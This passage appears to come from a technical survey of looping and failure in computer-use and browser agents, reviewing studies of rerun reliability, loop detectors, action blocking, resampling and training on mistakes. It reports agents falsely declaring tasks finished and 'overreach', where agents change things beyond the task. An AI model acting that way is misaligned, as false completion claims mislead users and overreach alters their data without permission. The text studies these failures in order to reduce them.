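Researchers can introduce a known fault and watch what the agent does, instead of starting from the log of a failed run. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, using seven websites that they ran themselves. Each of their 519 tasks has two versions with the same instruction, starting data and success criterion. One version uses the normal website, and the other adds a problem, such as a slow response, a misleading search result, or a "Saved" message for a change that the server never stored.

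To keep the comparison fair, the added problem must be the same every time, detectable by the agent, possible to overcome, realistic, and mainly a test of one ability. When people tried 140 of the tasks, the added problems lowered their success rate from 76.4 to 66.4 percent on the first attempt and from 80.7 to 75.0 percent on the second. The success rate of six agents that read the page as text fell more, by an average of 22.9 percentage points.

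Yin and colleagues sort the failures into three types. In a *belief failure*, the agent ends the run although a required change is missing. In an *action failure*, the agent never declares the task finished, usually because it repeats itself. In *overreach*, the agent makes the required changes but also alters something it shouldn't have. Three models worked both with the page text and with screenshots alone, and the table compares their failures on the altered websites.

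| Model and input | Belief failure | Action failure | Overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, text | 70.8% | 3.1% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, screenshots | 28.0% | 71.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4, text | 76.9% | 1.8% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.4, screenshots | 66.2% | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, text | 61.6% | 24.5% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, screenshots | 36.6% | 62.6% | 0.8% |

Almost all the action failures are loops, defined as at least five identical actions in a row. Across all agents, loops account for about 7 percent of the classified failures with text and 56 percent with screenshots alone. The true shares may be higher, because a run counts as a belief failure if the agent loops and then declares the task finished.

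The same models loop far more often when they work from screenshots, so the model alone can't explain the loops. But switching from text to screenshots changed how the agents clicked as well as what they saw. With text they clicked an element by its label, while with screenshots they had to supply coordinates. The harness also showed the last action and any resulting error message only to the text-based agents. Poor aim and missing feedback could both contribute to the repetition.

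Among the text-based agents, loops made up 25 percent of failures on tasks designed to test patience, compared with 3 to 10 percent on other types of task. Yin and colleagues suggest that agents mistake a slow response for a failed action and try again. They published failure classes only for the altered websites, so we can't subtract the loops that would have happened on the normal ones.

Raising the action limit made little difference. The researchers reran 36 failed Opus 4.7 runs that had reached the 40-action limit, this time allowing 60 actions. Twenty-eight failed again, and the eight that succeeded were split evenly between normal and altered websites.

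### How many reruns are enough

A loop can disappear in a rerun by chance. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports results from running OSWorld tasks ten times each with AgentS3 using GPT-5. The agent solved about 78 percent of the tasks at least once but only about 36 percent all ten times. The outcome therefore varied between runs on about 42 percent of the tasks, even though the task and the model stayed the same.

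The researchers measure reliability as the chance that k runs of a task all succeed. If c of n recorded runs succeeded, the estimate for one task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For a task solved in seven of ten runs, the estimate for three runs is 35/120, or 29 percent. If the agent's true success rate on this task is 70 percent, it will fail once and then succeed on the next attempt 21 percent of the time. Someone who made a useless change between these two attempts would think that it had worked.

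If a rerun without the change loops with probability q, and the change has no effect, then n reruns with the change will all avoid the loop with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Share of unchanged reruns that loop | Chance that one rerun avoids the loop by luck | Loop-free reruns needed to bring this below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2 |
| 60% | 40% | 4 |
| 30% | 70% | 9 |

The analyst doesn't know q and has to estimate it from unchanged reruns. The original run can't replace these reruns, because the analyst chose it for its loop. Suppose the agent loops in six of ten unchanged reruns and in two of ten reruns with a longer wait. If the wait made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 17 percent of the time. If the agent looped in none of the ten reruns with the longer wait, that figure would be about 1 percent.

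With many logs, the analyst can test the same change on all of them and count only those where the result differs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use McNemar's test for this kind of comparison:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of cases that improve and c the number that get worse. If a longer wait ends the loop in nine logs and causes a loop in two others, χ² is 49/11, or about 4.5. This is above 3.84, the usual threshold, which chance alone would exceed about 5 percent of the time.

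Turning off the model's randomness by setting its temperature to 0 doesn't remove the need for reruns. At that setting, UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 29.0 percent of tasks in an average run but only 20.5 percent in all three runs. Small differences in the environment must have changed the outcome. Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the behaviour under investigation. Compared with ordinary sampling, it made UI-TARS and OpenCUA more reliable and a Qwen model less reliable.

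Cosmetic changes to the screen can affect the result too. They reduced the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs from 61.2 to 55.7 percent. An analyst who reruns the changed version on a computer with a different desktop background has therefore made two changes, either of which could affect the result.

### When one change alters two things

Some tests change more than the analyst intends. A longer wait gives the application time to update the screen before the next screenshot, but it may also give a text field time to become active before the agent types. If the loop stops, the cause could have been either an outdated screenshot or an inactive text field. The analyst can rarely delay the screenshot without also delaying the next action, because the model needs the screenshot to choose that action. Recording which element has focus is a better way to distinguish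 the two causes.

Adding a sentence about the true state also makes the input longer and draws attention to the title. The analyst can compare its effect with that of an equally long sentence that is true but irrelevant, such as one about the colour of the slide. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made a similar comparison in a study of feedback. Without feedback, Kimi 2.5 solved 35.7 percent of tasks in all three runs. When it could retry up to five times but was told only that it had failed, the figure rose to 49.6 percent. When it was also told what was wrong, the figure reached 63.4 percent. Without the middle condition, the whole improvement would seem to come from the explanation.

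Cutting the history removes the repeated wording, but also the record that the action failed. Replacing it with a neutral summary keeps the facts, though the summary may make the failure more obvious than the original history did. If the loop stops with either change, copying becomes a more likely cause. If it stops only with the summary, the agent may only have needed a clearer account of what had gone wrong.

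Even deliberate experiments can combine several changes. About 40 percent of the altered tasks by Yin and colleagues have problems at two or three levels of the website. In one, the agent must buy the cheapest cable, but three similar products have the same price and the first two attempts to add anything to the basket have no effect. Pressing the button a third time is the right response, although it looks like the start of a loop. Similar-looking items alone lowered success by 4.8 percentage points, requests that had no effect alone lowered it by 51.5, and the two together lowered it by 57.1. The groups contain different tasks, so the researchers don't treat these figures as proof that the effects add up.

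### When the software can't be reset

Every test that reruns the application requires a way to restore it. Yin and colleagues controlled the websites and their data, so they could restore them exactly. Bang and colleagues left out tasks that needed Google Drive or a proxy server, and even on their own test computers, a replay sometimes diverged from the recorded run. On a live website, prices and search results change between attempts, and replaying a run that sent an email would send it again.

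Someone investigating a problem on live software can often use a test account or a copy of the document, and stop the replay before any step that can't be undone. A snapshot of the computer also helps, but it doesn't restore data on someone else's server.

Three of the tests don't need the application. If the log contains the model's complete input, the analyst can describe the true state, rewrite the history or resample, and then read the model's next action without executing it. Twenty single responses also usually cost much less than 20 complete runs. A better next action is enough to show what made the model choose Escape, though it doesn't guarantee that the agent would have finished the task.

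## Stopping loops during a run and training against them

A harness can interrupt a loop even if nobody knows what caused it. It can prompt the agent to try something else, block the repeated action, or return the agent to an earlier state. Developers can also train the model to detect and correct its mistakes.

### Telling the agent to change its approach

VLAA-GUI, the framework whose loop detector appeared in the section on counting, responds to loops at three levels. Han, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search*, define them as follows:

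1. If the agent performs the same action on the same target twice without visible change, it must interact in another way, for example through a menu instead of a keyboard shortcut.
2. If the same screen appears three times in a row without progress, it must change its strategy, for example by editing the file with code.
3. After every action, a separate model call reviews the recent steps and answers "keep" or "switch". After "switch", the harness forbids the repeated action and tells the agent to choose another.

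The reviewer is the same model that controls the agent, called with different instructions that forbid it from suggesting a specific action. The agent therefore has to find the alternative itself. The agent has more options than most because it can also pass work to a coding agent or ask a search agent for a short tutorial.

Only the reviewer could catch the loop in the 20-step example log, where the agent keeps double-clicking a slide title and pressing Escape. The first two levels would miss it because every action in the cycle changes the screen and no screen appears three times in a row.

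Han and colleagues compared the full system with a version that lacked all three levels. The table shows the share of tasks completed on OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena (WAA).

| Model and benchmark | Step budget | Without loop breaker | With loop breaker | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld | 15 | 62.70% | 64.13% | +1.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld | 50 | 69.67% | 71.11% | +1.44 |
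| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld | 100 | 71.63% | 71.67% | +0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, OSWorld | 15 | 49.30% | 43.15% | −6.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, OSWorld | 50 | 58.90% | 63.14% | +4.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, OSWorld | 100 | 66.95% | 68.77% | +1.82 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, WAA | 50 | 52.6% | 60.4% | +7.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, WAA | 100 | 55.8% | 61.0% | +5.2 |

Sonnet seldom loops, and with 100 steps it usually has time to recover by itself. Gemini loops more often and gains more from the loop breaker, except with 15 steps, where the loop breaker makes its results considerably worse. The researchers think this is because switching to another method takes steps that the agent can't spare. Sonnet's gain of 1.4 points is only about five of 361 tasks, and they don't report how much results vary between runs, so it could be due to chance.

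The loop breaker seems to shorten loops more than it prevents them, which makes sense because a program can detect a loop only after it begins. With Gemini and 100 steps, the share of failed runs that contained a loop fell from 20.7 to 16.2 percent, while the share of all steps spent in loops fell from 4.9 to 2.8 percent.

### Why written feedback often fails with small models

Lee and Choi built a simple imitation of this loop breaker for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that can run on local hardware. When the imitation detected a loop, it added a note to the next prompt with the evidence, the actions to avoid and a general direction to try. The agent still repeated the exact action in 61.5 percent of cases, and 92.8 percent ended in failure. In one example, the agent had tried several times to turn on a switch, and the note's only suggestion was to turn on the switch.

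Feedback about false claims of completion worked no better. After a verifier rejected a DONE action and explained what was missing, the agent again declared the task done in 73.4 percent of cases.

The 92.8 percent failure rate makes the feedback look worse than it is, because agents tend to loop on tasks they would fail anyway. Even with the researchers' own remedy, described below, 82 percent of the tasks that triggered loop recovery failed (158 of 192). The written notes did help a little overall, raising success on OSWorld from 35.3 to 37.0 percent.

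To benefit from such a note, the agent has to accept that it is stuck, find another method and turn it into an executable action. It must also give the new action a higher probability than the one it has been repeating. Lee and Choi argue that small models often can't write useful feedback about their own failure or turn it into a different action. Naming the action to avoid could also make that action more likely if the model tends to copy its input.

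Large models are generally better at following instructions, so the same note may be enough for them. But the comparison with VLAA-GUI also involves a difference in tools. An agent that can run code has an alternative when a switch doesn't respond, such as changing the setting in a file. The agent in the imitation had only the mouse and keyboard. Testing a large and a small model with the same note and the same tools would separate the effects of size and tools.

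### Refusing to carry out the repeated action

A harness can also block the repeated action itself. Li, Paik and Sui (2026), in *LocalLSTC*, do this in a system designed for small local models. It follows fixed rules:

| What happens | Response of the harness |
|---|---|
| The agent gives the same mouse or keyboard command for the third time in a row | Skip the command |
| The same screen action has had the same result five times | Skip the next attempt |
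| The same typed command or software function has had the same result three times | Skip the next attempt |
| Three steps in a row change nothing visible while the agent pursues the same subgoal | Warn the agent |
| Three skipped actions, warnings or rejected claims of completion follow one another | End the run as a failure |

A skipped action still uses up a step, and the agent is told to change its target, tool or approach. Steps with typed commands don't count towards the rule about visible changes, because these commands often change nothing on the screen.

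The first rule applies even if the screen changes each time, so an agent that presses Enter to page through a licence would have its third press skipped. The skip breaks the sequence, so the agent could press Enter twice more before the next skip. Ten presses would take 14 steps. The agent can avoid this delay by sending several key presses in one response, which the harness counts as one step.

In the example log, the first rule never applies because the double-clicks and Escapes alternate. The second rule might apply if it also counts repetitions with other actions in between. The first five double-clicks come at steps 3, 5, 7, 9 and 15, with the right-click and scrolling interrupting the cycle at steps 11 to 14. The harness would therefore first skip the double-click at step 17. By then the agent can no longer finish within 20 steps.

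Removing the rules for loops and stalls lowered Qwen3.5-9B's success rate on OSWorld from 47.6 to 45.1 percent. The average run lengthened from 26.1 to 29.8 steps and from 390 to 517 seconds.

The loss of 2.5 points is uncertain because Li and colleagues ran the reduced version only once. The full system stalled or repeated itself in 4.5 percent of tasks and scored an average of 34.3 percent on them. Even if all of these tasks had failed without the rules, the overall score would have dropped by only about 1.5 points. The rest of the loss could be due to chance or to an indirect effect of the rules on other runs.

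### Choosing from four new proposals

Lee and Choi combine blocking with resampling in their system, CANDID. Many runs reached the step limit without looping only when the budget was 15 steps, the smallest they tested. More steps or more past screenshots mainly shifted failures towards agents falsely claiming to have finished, as earlier sections described.

The researchers therefore designed one remedy for loops and another for false completions. Loop recovery works as follows:

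1. A program compares the proposed action with the last five. It flags the third click of the same type within 80 pixels of the earlier ones, the third identical key press or text entry, and cycles of two to four actions.
2. The agent's model judges whether the run is really stuck. It doesn't learn what the program found, so that the alarm can't influence its answer.
3. If the model confirms the loop, it generates four new proposals. For the Qwen models, the temperature rises from 0.7 to 1.0, and a note lists what to avoid.
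4. The harness removes invalid actions, DONE, and any proposal that matches the repeated action.
5. The model chooses from the remaining proposals. If none remain, the harness carries out the original action.

Step 3 depends on a looping model still being able to propose different actions. When loop recovery triggered, all four proposals were distinct in 47.7 percent of cases and identical in 8.4 percent. But in 83.9 percent of cases, all four were the same type of action, such as four clicks in different places. This variety helps when the agent has missed a button, but less when it needs a keyboard shortcut.

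In the example log, the program could recognise the cycle at step 6, when the agent proposes its second Escape. Blocking Escape would help there, because the title is open and the agent only has to enter the new text. However, the filter would also block every other key press, because it tells actions apart by position and key presses have none. The agent would then have to select the old title with the mouse instead of Ctrl+A.

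If the program recognised the cycle only at step 7, it would instead block the double-click, which is the right action at that point because the title is closed. Whether blocking helps in a cycle can therefore depend on which of the two actions the program blocks.

As a remedy for false completions, the harness also samples four more proposals whenever the agent declares the task done, and accepts DONE only if all the valid proposals agree. Lee and Choi chose each model's remedies based on its behaviour in earlier runs, including how often it exactly repeated its previous action.

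| Model | Steps that repeat the previous action | Remedies used | Gain with 50 steps | Gain with 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.12% | Loop recovery | 2.02 points | 2.01 points |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 29.79% | Both | 3.49 points | 4.26 points |
| OpenCUA-7B | 7.09% | Completion check | 3.84 points | 4.54 points |

The gains are averages over five runs on OSWorld. OpenCUA has the largest gain, but it doesn't use loop recovery. The two-point gain for Qwen3-VL-8B is the best estimate of what loop recovery achieves alone, and it is not much larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was 1.0 to 1.8 points. Adding the completion check may account for part of the larger gain with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B.

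With Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, sampling new proposals at every step lowered the agent's success rate from 35.3 to 23.5 percent and raised the number of runs that reached the 50-step limit from 135 to 239. A model that keeps choosing between alternatives may never follow one plan long enough to finish it.

### Going back to an earlier step

A supervisor model can also return the agent to a state before the loop. This removes unwanted changes in the application, but the agent may make the same choice again. When Bang and colleagues restored earlier states during complete runs, the gains were small and two of the four models did worse.

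The idea has shown more promise in preparing training data. *Learning with Challenges* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to explore phone applications and another to supervise it. The supervisor reads the exploration history, limits the number of steps in each application, and sends the explorer back when it finds an abnormal pattern of actions. A third agent then writes a task description and reasoning to match the recorded actions.

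Training on 500 of these runs raised Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, from 31.0 to 45.7 percent. Turning off the supervisor's ability to send the explorer back lowered performance by 4.4 to 12.2 percent across two benchmarks, the largest loss from removing any component tested.

The result suggests that clean training examples matter, but it doesn't suggest that a supervisor would help the finished agent during a task. The scores measure completed tasks and correct actions, not how often the trained agents loop. Some of the training examples also still contained redundant moves between screens.

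### Training on mistakes

Error-free examples alone can't teach an agent what to do after a mistake. *GUI-Reflection* therefore adds examples of mistakes and corrections to the training of InternVL2.5-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Other AI models produce these examples, so people don't have to label them.

The first stage teaches three skills. In one exercise, the model sees two consecutive screenshots and the purpose of an action, and decides whether the action achieved it. In another, it chooses the action that would undo the previous one. In the third, it tries again to locate a target after learning that its earlier answer was wrong.

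The second stage turns successful recordings into examples of recovery in two ways. One is to change the task so that a correct action becomes a plausible mistake. Suppose a recorded user opened "Display" to change the brightness. If the new task is to change the volume, opening "Display" is wrong, and the model learns to recognise this and go back. It can then learn from a further example to open "Sound" instead.

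The other method leaves the task unchanged and inserts an action that has no effect, such as scrolling down at the bottom of a page. The history then contains the useless action and a second copy of the screenshot. The model learns to mention the failed attempt and continue with the correct action from the original recording.

This second method directly counters the copycat habit described earlier, because the repeated screenshot is a sign the agent should do something other than scroll again.

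In the third stage, the model practises on 215 types of phone task in 11 applications and learns from its errors. A program keeps the good steps from successful runs. For failed runs, it looks for the part before the first error and adds examples of the action the agent should have taken and examples of a suitable response after the error. These examples should match the agent's real weaknesses better than artificial mistakes do.

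The artificial examples contain one useless action followed immediately by a correction, so they teach the agent to stop a loop at the start but not to escape one after ten repetitions. They also rarely resemble errors that become visible much later, such as choosing the wrong chart type and noticing only once the chart is finished.

The model may also learn to treat every unchanged screen as a failure. It might then repeat or undo a successful save, or click again before a page has loaded. Adding examples in which waiting or continuing is correct would reduce this risk. The method for generating the return to an earlier screen assumes that "back" restores that screen exactly, but a real application may have lost unsaved text.

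### False alarms, extra computation and false completions

A more sensitive loop detector interrupts useful work more often. When Lee and Choi lowered the threshold from three repetitions to two, the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 34.8 to 33.0 percent, almost the same as the 32.8 percent without loop recovery. Raising the threshold to four or five made little difference, so warning slightly late did less harm than warning early in this test.

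A different action is also not always better. In the Miniconda example, the agent was pressing Enter to page through a licence, and loop recovery replaced the next press with typing "n". If the installer had been showing the prompt to accept the terms at that moment, it might have treated the "n" as a refusal.

The amount of extra computation depends mainly on how often the harness calls a model. On a set of 60 OSWorld tasks, adding VLAA-GUI's loop breaker raised the number of model calls per task from 28.4 to at least 41.5, although the agent took fewer actions (14.3 instead of 16.8). The reviewer runs after every action. CANDID calls a model only after its program raises an alarm or the agent declares the task done. With Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, CANDID increased the average time per task by 10 percent, from 359 to 396 seconds. Simple counters like those in LocalLSTC need almost no extra computation,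 but they miss more complicated loops.

Some runs also end in a false claim of completion instead of a loop. With CANDID and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the average number of runs that reached the 50-step limit fell from 135 to 117 out of 361. About 13 more tasks succeeded, but false completions rose from 97 to 105, even with the completion check. In VLAA-GUI, which has its own check, 86 percent of Gemini's failed runs with 100 steps still ended in a false completion.

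Stricter checks have the opposite effect. With OpenCUA-7B and a 100-step limit, requiring all proposals to agree on DONE reduced false completions from 241 to 172 but raised the number of runs that reached the limit from 19 to 65. This may be better for the user even when the task fails, because a false completion may go unnoticed, while a run that reaches its limit is clearly unfinished.

### Why a successful remedy doesn't identify the cause

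The same remedy can stop loops with different causes. If an agent switches from clicking a button to using a keyboard shortcut, it avoids a poorly aimed click, a broken button and wrongly scaled coordinates. The new action also interrupts any pattern the model was copying from its history.

Suppose the harness in the example log blocks the model's Escape at step 6, while the title is open. The four explanations from the section on logs lead to these predictions:

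| Explanation | Likely effect of blocking Escape |
|---|---|
| The model misses the text cursor | It tries another action and may enter the new title |
| The first typing attempt came before the field had focus | The field is now active, so a second attempt can work |
| The model copies its history | A different action interrupts the pattern |
| The harness itself adds the Escape | Nothing changes, because the model never proposes Escape |

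If the agent then finishes the task, that is evidence against the last explanation but does little to distinguish the other three. The agent might also have left the loop at that step without help, as some agents do.

CANDID changes even more at once. It adds a note, filters the proposals, asks the model to choose again and, for the Qwen models, raises the temperature. The extra calls also take time, and a slow page may finish loading while they run. If the loop ends, an analyst can't tell which of these changes was responsible.

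An operator who needs the task finished can apply the remedy first and look for the cause later. Before it intervenes, the harness should save the model's complete input, the proposed action and, where possible, the state of the application, so that an analyst can return to that point and change one thing at a time.
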